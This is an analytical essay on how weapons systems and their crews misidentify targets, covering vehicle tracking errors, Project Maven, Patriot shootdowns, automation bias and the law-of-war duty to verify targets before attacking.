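A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September 2026 that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the deaths were neither collateral damage from an attack on the neighbouring compound nor the result of a stray missile. The mission also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

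An Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile had struck the school. Shalev reports that the head of Central Command acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump had said in March that Iran hit the school, and his administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

It is less clear what the planners knew. The UN mission said the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described preventable failures, including a warning that never arrived. Both accounts could be true if the planners knew their records were unreliable in general but didn't know this building was a school. The Pentagon's findings might settle this. The department opened an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the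 strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

### Losing one vehicle and following another

The identification of a vehicle can be right at first and become wrong later. Suppose a drone is following a hostile pickup truck at 15 metres per second when the truck passes behind a row of buildings. After 12 seconds, the tracking software predicts that the truck is 180 metres further on. If the speed estimate has a typical error of 3 metres per second, the predicted position is uncertain by about 36 metres.

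The hostile truck has stopped behind the buildings. A civilian pickup comes out 20 metres from the predicted point, which gives a d² of only 0.3. The software accepts it as the same vehicle and gives it the label "hostile". Better recognition of truck types would not prevent this misassociation, because both vehicles are pickups.

Movement can reveal some swaps. If the truck disappears and a similar one appears 400 metres away five seconds later, a single vehicle would have had to travel at 80 metres per second, or 288 kilometres an hour, so the software should not match the two as the same truck.

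This check helps less as the gap gets longer. In a minute, a car averaging up to 15 metres per second could reach anywhere the roads allow within 900 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 2.5 square kilometres, and if it contained 40 moving cars per square kilometre, as many as 100 could be the missing one.

The check can fail within seconds when two cars slow down at a junction, wait side by side and then leave on different roads at about the same speed. If a bus hides them while they wait, the measurements fit either pairing of arriving and departing cars equally well, and the software can only guess which car is which. The risk grows over a long pursuit. A tracker that stayed on the right car at 98 percent of such junctions would have only a 67 percent chance of passing 20 of them without a swap.

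### Is this still the same vehicle?

Lewis and Ilachinski propose software to catch this error. It would compare the vehicle now in view with the one the force was tracking earlier, and alert the crew if a civilian vehicle seemed to have replaced a threatening one. A system could compare size, colour, shape, damage or a load on the roof. This is a narrower task than recognising every type of vehicle, but it depends on a good earlier view of the target. Two white cars of the same model could still look identical, and the same car can look different from a new angle.

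Most warnings could be false even if the software worked quite well. Suppose a crew loses sight of vehicles 1,000 times, and a different vehicle takes the target's place in 20 of those gaps. Software that catches 80 percent of swaps and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other cases would give 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones. It would also miss four swaps, so the absence of a warning would not prove that the vehicle was the same. The false warnings may be worth accepting, because they take up the crew's time in identifying the vehicle again, while a missed swap could lead the crew to attack civilians.

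### How often do video trackers swap identities?

Researchers test trackers on videos in which people have marked the true identity of each object in every frame. The tracker gives each object a number, and testers count an identity switch whenever the number attached to a real object changes. A common overall score, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), combines these switches with other errors:

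MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / (true objects, added up over all frames)

This score depends little on identity, as results from ByteTrack, a widely used tracker from 2021, show. On MOT17, a standard set of street videos, its paper reports 83,721 missed objects, 25,491 false detections and 2,196 identity switches, out of 564,228 true objects, for a MOTA of 80.3 percent. Without the identity switches, it would have been 80.6 percent.

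The 2,196 switches amount to one for every 257 frames in which a person was visible, or about one every nine seconds at 30 frames a second. The count does not separate dangerous switches from the rest, many of which would be fairly harmless in a weapon. If a person walks behind a lamppost and comes out with a new number, the system loses the old label and the crew has to identify the person again. A switch is dangerous when a person takes over someone else's number, because the label attached to that number then applies to the wrong person.

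Another score, IDF1, gives more weight to keeping the same identity throughout a video. It pairs each real object with one of the tracker's numbers and measures how much of the time the pairing holds:

IDF1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missing)

Here "correct" counts the frames in which an object has its paired number, "wrong" counts the times a number is given to anything other than its paired object, and "missing" counts the frames in which an object lacks its paired number. Suppose a tracker follows two cars perfectly for 100 frames but swaps their numbers after frame 60. Only two of the 200 labels count as identity switches, so MOTA is 99 percent. But each car has its paired number for only 60 of the 100 frames, so IDF1 is 60 percent.

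The difference matters most when the objects look alike, as in DanceTrack, a 2021 set of videos of groups of dancers who often wear similar clothes and cross in front of one another.

| ByteTrack's approximate score | MOT17 street videos | DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 80% | 90% |
| IDF1 | 77% | 53% |

ByteTrack found the dancers more reliably than the pedestrians but was much worse at keeping track of who was who. Newer trackers have scored above 70 percent IDF1 on the dance videos. None of these results gives a swap rate for military drones. Vehicles seen from the air are smaller in the image and may disappear for longer, although they usually move more predictably than dancers.

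### Ordinary errands in Kabul

A crew can follow the same car all day and still misunderstand what its driver is doing. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, acting on intelligence, US forces were watching for another attacker in a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. They followed one for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a missile, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

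The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation. He had spent the day collecting colleagues, making stops around the city and loading containers into the car. The people watching thought he was preparing for an attack. The New York Times later found that the containers held water.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for an existing belief. He found no violation of the law. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time. He also told reporters that the force had failed to find the Corolla it should have been following. If so, the error began as a misassociation,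 and misperception then reinforced it.

Ahmadi's movements were consistent with the label, because a bomber could have made the same stops, but they were weak evidence for it. Suppose 1,000 white Corollas were on the road, one belonged to an attacker, and 5 percent of the innocent drivers made similar stops. About 50 innocent drivers would then fit the pattern, so a car that fitted it would have only about a 2 percent chance of being the attacker's.

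Watching for longer does not necessarily correct the mistake. If an innocent driver has a 10 percent chance of doing something suspicious in any hour, he has a 57 percent chance of doing so at least once in eight hours. A crew that notes each suspicious act but ignores the ordinary hours will tend to become more certain as the day goes on.

Lewis and Ilachinski argue that several of their proposed tools might have helped avert civilian harm in a strike in Kabul, Afghanistan. One tool would alert a crew when more people appear near a target, which could have drawn attention to the child there. But it is easier to choose the right tool after an investigation than before a strike, and they call for much more work.

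Software can also draw attention to a vehicle that a crew would otherwise have ignored. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack in Barisha, Syria, in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017 to analyse drone video, detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack.

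A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat.

### Somalia before and after Maven

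Shabibi also examined whether US strikes in Somalia harmed more civilians after Maven arrived there. *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, dates the system's arrival to December 2017, at Baledogle Airbase. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. The Intercept and Airwars jointly published the results on 18 November 2026, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

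The first two rows below give the totals from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the article. The third row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
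| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher death rate per strike.

The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The rates of one in seven for the earlier strikes and one in five for the later ones correspond to about 9 and 31 strikes. If the underlying risk had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

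The increase in strikes is much clearer, but Maven was not the only change. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. Strikes surged the month after the designation, eight months before Maven arrived. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

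Maven could still have contributed by increasing the total number of deaths without making any single strike less accurate, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and according to the article, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample.

According to Manson's book, Maven's first models correctly detected less than 30 percent of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

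The strike records also have limits. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* notes that several forces can carry out drone strikes in Somalia, so a broad count of US strikes may include someone else's attack, while a narrow one may miss covert US attacks. Even the attackers may not know whom they killed. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a 2018 strike in which a US task force mistook a woman and child for one man and never learned how many people had died.

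Palantir, which now supplies Maven's main platform, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was "critical" to deterring wars and protecting civilians. The Somalia figures do not support that claim, but they cannot disprove it, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died under the looser rules without Maven. A fairer test would compare similar strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and in the same period. The Pentagon would have to disclose which strikes used it.

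## What should a system and its crew do when the evidence conflicts?

When a check finds a conflict between a label and the evidence, the crew or the software still has to choose between firing, holding and looking for more evidence, sometimes within seconds. The best choice depends largely on how rare real enemies are in the area and how much harm a delay would cause.

### Most hostile labels can be wrong

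During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board. Suppose the Patriot system had labelled one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile and labelled all nine missiles correctly. Of its 50 missile labels, 41 (82 percent) would have been wrong, even though it labelled 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly.

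Suppose a second check clears 90 percent of the false labels but also 5 percent of the true ones. All these error rates are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Friendly flights labelled hostile | Missiles labelled hostile | Hostile labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first label | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| After the second check | 4.1 | 8.55 | 32% |

The second check removes the hostile label from about 37 friendly flights, but about a third of the remaining hostile labels are wrong. The check also has a 37 percent chance of clearing at least one of the nine real missiles.

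The true rate of mislabelling in Iraq may have been much lower. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, or about one flight in 20,000, but that figure leaves out any flights the system mislabelled without firing on them.

The same software's hostile labels would be far more reliable in a mass attack. With 100 missiles and only 1,000 friendly flights, one of its 101 hostile labels would be wrong. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited that kind of attack much better than it suited conditions in Iraq.

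### How certain is certain enough?

One way to set a threshold for firing is to compare the expected loss from each choice. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, F the loss from shooting down a harmless aircraft, and M the loss from letting a hostile one through. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and not firing has an expected loss of p × M. Firing is the better choice when

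p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missile would kill 50 people if it got through. If the target might instead be an airliner carrying 200 people, firing is expected to kill fewer people than holding fire only when the probability that the target is a missile is above a threshold of 200/250, or 80 percent. If it might instead be a friendly fighter with a crew of two, the threshold is 2/52, or about 4 percent.

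In the Iraq example, a target with a hostile label has an 18 percent chance of being a missile. That is well above the 4 percent threshold, so firing is the better choice under the formula, even though more than four in five of these targets are friendly jets. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares only firing now with never firing, and a crew can often wait and check. It also counts only deaths, while the law restricts attacks in cases of doubt regardless of the result.

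### What waiting costs

The table below adds the option to wait. It compares firing on all 50 targets labeled hostile with running the second check first and firing only on the targets that remain. It counts every friendly aircraft fired on as lost. In the first row the interceptors never miss, and in the others each has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile.

| Assumptions | Expected deaths if the crew fires at once | Expected deaths if the crew checks first |
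|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs nothing | 82 | 31 |
| Waiting leaves time for one interceptor instead of two | 100 | 116 |
| The same, but one of the 41 friendly aircraft is an airliner with 200 people on board | 298 | 136 |

If waiting doesn't reduce the chance of stopping a missile, checking first saves many lives, even though the check sometimes clears a real missile. In the second row, the delay cuts the chance of stopping each missile from 96 to 80 percent, and firing at once becomes slightly better. The two choices break even when the delay lowers that chance by about 12 percentage points. If even one of the friendly flights is an airliner, checking first is better again.

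The time available to investigate depends on the target's speed and distance. Suppose a battery must fire at least 60 seconds before the target arrives. The contact in the earlier warship example, 60 kilometres away, would arrive in five minutes, which leaves the crew four minutes to investigate. If it were closing at 800 metres per second instead of 200, they would have 15 seconds. Waiting does little harm until the last useful moment to fire, unless firing earlier would have left time for a second shot. At that moment the crew can no longer wait, and the simple threshold applies.

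Accounts differ on how much time the Patriot crew had before it shot down the Tornado in 2003. The British inquiry put it at about a minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds. A crew could question a neighbouring unit in a minute, but in ten seconds it could do little more than act on a check that the software had already run.

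Many attacks have no such deadline. If a building on a target list may no longer be a barracks, M is usually small, because the force can strike it tomorrow. A hold then does little harm and could prevent an attack on a school.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep tracking | The target's movement will soon rule out one of the possible types | A real attacker gets closer |
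| Use another sensor | The second sensor doesn't share equipment with the first | It may need time to find the target |
| Warn the target | Its crew is listening and can tell whom the warning is for | Silence proves very little |
| Ask another unit | That unit can see the target itself | It may only repeat an out-of-date record |
| Pass the decision to a person | The person has time and can see the conflict | The person may simply approve the label |

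During a hold, the system can keep following the target and ready a missile while the crew investigates, delaying only the shot. A crew can also call a hold after an attack has begun. CNA reports that in the 2010 strike in Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear. They stopped firing and radioed that they might have hit civilians, but by then it was too late for most of the victims.

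Using a weapon's radar to examine a target more closely can also create a new danger. On 25 March 2003, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it, according to the Defense Science Board's summary. A passive sensor such as a camera would not have alarmed the pilot.

A radio warning works only if the right pilot hears it and recognises their own aircraft in the description. The Vincennes addressed some of its warnings to an "Iranian F-14", which no airline pilot would have answered. If a warning gives the aircraft's position, height and course, the pilot can tell who it is meant for even when the ship has misidentified the aircraft.

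Asking another unit can make matters worse when that unit doesn't know. CNA describes how two US A-10 pilots near Basra, on 28 March 2003, noticed something orange on a convoy and thought it might be a panel marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who replied that they were well clear of friendly forces. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. Their question was sensible, but the controller answered based on where they believed friendly forces were. Someone who could see the convoy might have answered differently.

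Five days earlier, in Nasiriyah, a controller told another A-10 crew that no friendly forces were beyond a certain bridge. A company of US Marines had already crossed it, and at least ten of them died.

Sometimes a person who could identify the target is close enough to ask. In February 2010, US snipers in Afghanistan shot a man carrying what looked like a weapon. Afghan police officers working beside them then realised he was a local farmer.

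The last response, passing the decision to a person, needs a rule for when nobody answers. The Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 reportedly could not reach his command centre and fired anyway. An autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operators faces the same problem. Holding fire is the obvious default when the decision can wait, but it is a harder choice for a system protecting a ship from missiles that are seconds away.

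### When a hold costs lives

The main objection to holding fire is that it can lead to the deaths of the people the weapon is supposed to protect. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get Air Force permission before each engagement. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, quote Hawley's later judgement that this decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave so little time. *Who Goes There*, a US report from 1993, had already identified fear of friendly fire as the main limit on using fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area, and it argues that better identification could allow faster attacks.

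One reply is that the permission rule delayed every shot, including those where all the evidence agreed. A hold triggered only by conflicting evidence would delay far fewer shots. In the Iraq example, the second check would hold fire on fewer than one of the nine real missiles, on average.

Another option is to do more of the identification work before the target appears. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are routes set aside for friendly aircraft coming home. A crew that knows these routes can check a contact against them in seconds without calling anyone.

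US-led forces in Afghanistan tried something similar on the ground from 2009. They studied normal civilian activity before operations and placed snipers in advance to rely less on artillery and bombs. Civilian casualties fell, and CNA found no apparent harm to the missions and no rise in the force's own casualties. This is encouraging, but a patrol can often withdraw or wait for hours, which a missile battery cannot do.

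If an enemy knew that conflicting evidence would delay fire, it would also have a reason to create some. A hold therefore needs a time limit and a way for the crew to end it. In a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, a long hold would probably lead to more deaths than it prevented.

### Why crews miss or ignore a warning

In 2004 Hawley's team studied the causes of the Patriot shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of the US Army's air-defence centre. Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. But the crews' training and procedures never covered this problem, and the crews had learned to trust the system.

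Training consisted largely of fixed drills, which made crews fast but gave them little practice in noticing when something was wrong. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but he does not put most of the blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. He also criticises his own field, human factors, whose specialists had been assessing Patriot for about 20 years without raising the alarm.

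The Army then revised the software and created a new command post to give Patriot units a better picture of the air around them. In a test of these changes that ended in 2006, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still far too common. Hawley thought the crews had been poorly trained for the test, so the result suggests that better equipment could not make up for poor training, but it doesn't show that the new equipment was useless. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises", which would give them experience of the system being wrong.

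Crews can also learn to ignore alerts if they see too many. In the Iraq example, running the second check on the 50 hostile labels would raise about 37 alerts, almost all of them justified. If the system also checked every friendly flight and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the correct labels, crews would see more than 2,000 extra alerts, and fewer than 2 percent of all alerts would point to a real mistake. Designers can avoid much of this problem by having the system interrupt the crew only when a doubtful label could lead to a shot.

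Expectation affects how people read a display. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian military research, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and each had to decide whether to shoot in 48 encounters with soldiers. Before some sets of encounters, they were told to expect a threat. These warnings did not significantly improve their detection of enemies, but slightly increased the number of friendly or neutral soldiers they mistook for enemies. This is weak evidence because the increase was only marginally significant, but it fits what happened on the Vincennes.

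In a related experiment by Bryant and Smith, participants shot more friends when friends might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with the enemy. When the enemy's features were uncertain, participants missed more enemies but did not shoot more friends. A crew therefore needs to know what might make a friendly aircraft look hostile that day, such as a failed transponder.

Some warnings never reach the crew. The captain of the Sides doubted that Flight 655 was a threat but assumed that the Vincennes's crew knew better, and the Gettysburg's watch team did not know that the ship's IFF was faulty. A display that showed "IFF not working" in place of "no reply" would remove one false sign of hostility. It is harder for software to get a colleague to voice doubts, but procedures can help by having a second unit identify the target before it hears the first unit's identification.

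### Experiments on trust in identification aids

Bode and Watts point out that the Patriot crews trusted their system too much, while the Vincennes crew disregarded correct readings. Operators need to know when their system is likely to be wrong, because telling them to be more sceptical in general would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

Bryant summarises a series of experiments on this by Wang, Jamieson, Hollands and Neyedli. They studied a rifle-mounted aid that sends a laser query to a transponder on the target's helmet. As with aircraft IFF, a reply confirms a friend, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the target is an enemy.

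The researchers calculated how willing an ideal participant would be to shoot, given the proportion of enemies and the penalty for each mistake, and compared this with what people did. If shooting a friend and missing an enemy are equally bad, and 80 percent of the targets that don't reply are enemies, the participant should hold fire only when what they see favours "friend" by more than four to one. If only 60 percent are enemies, that threshold falls to 1.5 to one. Someone who requires the same visual evidence in both cases is relying on the aid too much in the second case or too little in the first.

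Participants struggled to estimate how reliable the aid was. The more they trusted its feedback, the more they relied on it, so misjudging its reliability could lead them to rely too much on a poor aid or too little on a good one. When the researchers told them the aid's true reliability, they trusted and relied on it more appropriately.

In a later experiment on how to display this information, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability appeared as part of the identification symbol rather than separately. They were also better at telling friends from enemies when the symbol faded as reliability fell. An air-defence display could likewise make a "hostile" label based on one doubtful source look different from one based on several.

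Experimenters, however, know the aid's true reliability because they set it, while in combat it changes with the mix of targets and the state of their transponders. A high reliability figure from peacetime tests could therefore mislead a crew as badly as having no figure.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a test in which 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets. They wore goggles that dimmed their view and used an identification aid that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. The amount of light the goggles let through had a significant effect. Twelve soldiers are too few to show how often soldiers would misidentify targets in combat, but the test was closer to real shooting than a computer simulation is.

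The way an aid is presented can also affect whether people follow its advice. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people a target-detection task and advice from an imperfect aid. The aid was either an "expert" or a "novice" and reported a confidence of 25, 50 or 75 percent. Participants were more willing to follow the expert when its confidence was high, which is sensible only if the confidence is well calibrated.

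In a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Some received advice from a human and others from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, an effect that levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers did not assign people their level of knowledge, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public, not trained crews. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a short introductory course would protect operators from automation bias.

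### Is the person who fires the main safeguard?

Many proposals for controlling autonomous weapons would have a person make or approve the final decision to fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog, goes further and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

In a 2018 study, CNA argues that this debate focuses too much on the moment of firing. Besides the misidentifications in Kunar and Uruzgan, it cites a comparison of strikes in Afghanistan, where the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft. People decided whether to fire in both cases, so the presence of a person cannot explain the difference. CNA attributes it to complicated command arrangements and poor sharing of information around the drones, but cautions that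 the finding applies to that period and setting.

CNA lists several earlier points at which people could have prevented a Patriot battery from mistakenly shooting down an F/A-18. Planners could have created return corridors for friendly jets. The crew of an early-warning aircraft had already identified the jets as friendly and could have compared tracks with the Patriot operators. The operators could also have told a higher headquarters what they were about to engage. CNA wants to keep human judgement and apply more of it earlier, when people have time to think.

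Bode and Watts agree that operators often have little real control, but they draw a different conclusion. In automatic mode, they write, a Patriot operator has only a few seconds to veto a shot. For most of a shift the operator has too little to do to stay alert, and during an attack there is too much to take in. They set three conditions for meaningful control:

- The operator understands how the system chooses targets and where it is weak.
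- The operator understands the situation around the target.
- The operator can question the system's choice before it fires.

They want international law to require all three, along with the ability to abort an attack. They consider control at the point of use decisive because planners cannot foresee every situation. The study identifies what was missing when control failed, but its detailed cases are all failures, so it cannot show how often operators lack real control in ordinary use.

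The two studies disagree most about a weapon that fires too fast for anyone to check its target. CNA would consider allowing it where civilians are rare and easy to recognise, if earlier safeguards keep mistakes low. Bode and Watts's conditions would rule it out however well it performed in tests. For a ship's last defence against a supersonic missile, CNA's position seems more practical, since no operator could meet the three conditions in time. Near an airport or a route used by returning jets, Bode and Watts's conditions are a better guide, because the earlier safeguards repeatedly failed there.

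In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience that a person should make the final decision. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and a machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he believes AI cannot make the judgements about intent and context that close ground combat requires.

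His case is better evidence for flagging contradictions than for leaving the decision to a human, since an experienced leader decided wrongly. It is also unclear what the software would have flagged, because all the reports he received supported the same conclusion. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where he thinks objects are easy to tell apart. The sky does contain fewer objects than a city street, but crews still misidentified and shot down Flight 655, the Tornado and Flight 752.

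A final decision-maker's value depends on whether that person sees anything the software has not already used. In the Iraq example, about four friendly flights are still labelled hostile after the second check. An operator who independently recognises half of these mistakes would save about two aircraft, while one who sees only the word "hostile" and trusts the system would save none.

Some weapons already leave no person able to hold fire when the evidence conflicts. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. According to the Ukrainian manufacturer, AI identified the targets within an area that people had selected. Once the drones were in the air, only their software could have held fire.

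## What do the law of war and testing demand of these checks?

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it doesn't mention kinematic checks, sensor fusion or software that holds fire. Lawyers disagree about how a force can meet that requirement when a machine picks the target. A force also needs evidence that a check works, and showing that its mistakes are rare takes a lot of testing.

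### The duty to verify a target

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military |
| 57(2)(b) | They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military |
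| 50(1) | In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian |
| 52(3) | In case of doubt, they must presume that a normally civilian object, such as a school, is not serving a military purpose |
| 36 | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances |

More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so the treaty did not govern their war in 2026. But *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that the duty to verify is also part of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions and has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. In July 2023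 the Pentagon added a presumption of civilian status to its Law of War Manual, where it had previously denied that customary law contained one.

A mistaken attack does not breach this duty if the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. The duty also fits air defence imperfectly. The Protocol defines an attack as violence "against the adversary", so shooting down a friendly jet is mainly a matter for a force's own regulations. Article 57's detailed rules mostly protect civilians on land. For fighting at sea or in the air, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", which is arguably a slightly lower standard.

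### How sure must an attacker be?

The Protocol does not say how much doubt should stop an attack. Sari collects several answers from military manuals and an official commentary.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1987 commentary on the Protocol | Seek more information even if the doubt is slight |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
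| United Kingdom | A substantial doubt protects the target |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation |

These standards could lead to different decisions on the same evidence. In the earlier Iraq example, a target labelled hostile had an 18 percent chance of being a missile, which rose to 68 percent if the label passed a second check. If the harmless aircraft had been airliners, 68 percent would have met Norway's standard but probably not France's, and 18 percent would have met neither.

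Sari thinks looking for one fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would cause. The expected-loss formula weighs similar things, but it can be far more permissive than the law. When the target could be either a missile or a jet with a crew of two, firing had the lower expected loss if the chance of a missile was above 4 percent. The threshold would be the same for a light aircraft carrying two civilians, so the formula would support firing even if the attacker was 95 percent sure the aircraft was civilian. It is hard to see how that attacker could claim to have resolved the doubt.

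### When a machine picks the target

Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the law allows an attack on that kind of target, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one the information describes. The last task, which Sari calls individuation, is the legal counterpart of checking for misassociation.

One of Sari's examples is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies to a chosen area and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives onto a radar whose signal matches. Before launch, people decide that such radars are lawful targets and choose which signals count as a match. They can't verify the particular radar, because they don't yet know which one the weapon will find. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after launch and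 that the machine has to perform part of it.

By contrast, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. They therefore have to assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon, for the whole area and time it will be active. The ICRC thinks this is realistic only under strict limits. The weapon should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships, and only where there are no civilians.

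Sari objects that when someone activates the weapon, there is no specific object to assess. If the law allowed only people to make that assessment, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado supports Sari's description of the problem. It would have been correct to decide in advance that anti-radiation missiles are lawful targets, but identifying this particular object as one still depended on the machine. The ICRC's limits would still help, because a weapon used where there are few harmless objects has fewer chances to mistake one for a target.

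Another objection, which Sari cites from Damian Copeland, is that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" in the rules assume a human mind. Sari replies that a machine can follow the presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That works only if the machine's confidence is reliably low when there is real doubt. In the earlier image-recognition example, software that had not been trained on combine harvesters labelled one a military truck with 87 percent confidence, so a threshold of 80 percent would have let the attack proceed. To come closer to what the law means by doubt, the system would also have to hold fire when no known type fits the target well or when its sources conflict.

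Sari argues that the law requires human involvement, other things being equal, if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine can. But Sari would allow a force to delegate all four tasks to a capable machine if involving people would slow the attack so much that it lost almost all its military advantage. This exception could become very wide, because a force can make human verification infeasible by building a weapon too fast for anyone to supervise. Lawyers reviewing such a weapon therefore need to ask whether it had to be that fast.

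### Could machines follow the law better than soldiers?

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on sound judgement, whereas real soldiers are biased, tired, frightened and sometimes angry. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than people do, because sensors and AI are improving quickly. Heller proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which would shift attention from supervising each attack to approving the weapon.

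The Vincennes case supports part of this argument. The ship's computer recorded the airliner's altitude correctly while frightened crew members reported that it was diving. But in the Patriot cases the computer supplied the wrong label, so removing the crew would not have prevented the error. These cases show that both crews and computers can fail, but there are too few of them to show which fails more often.

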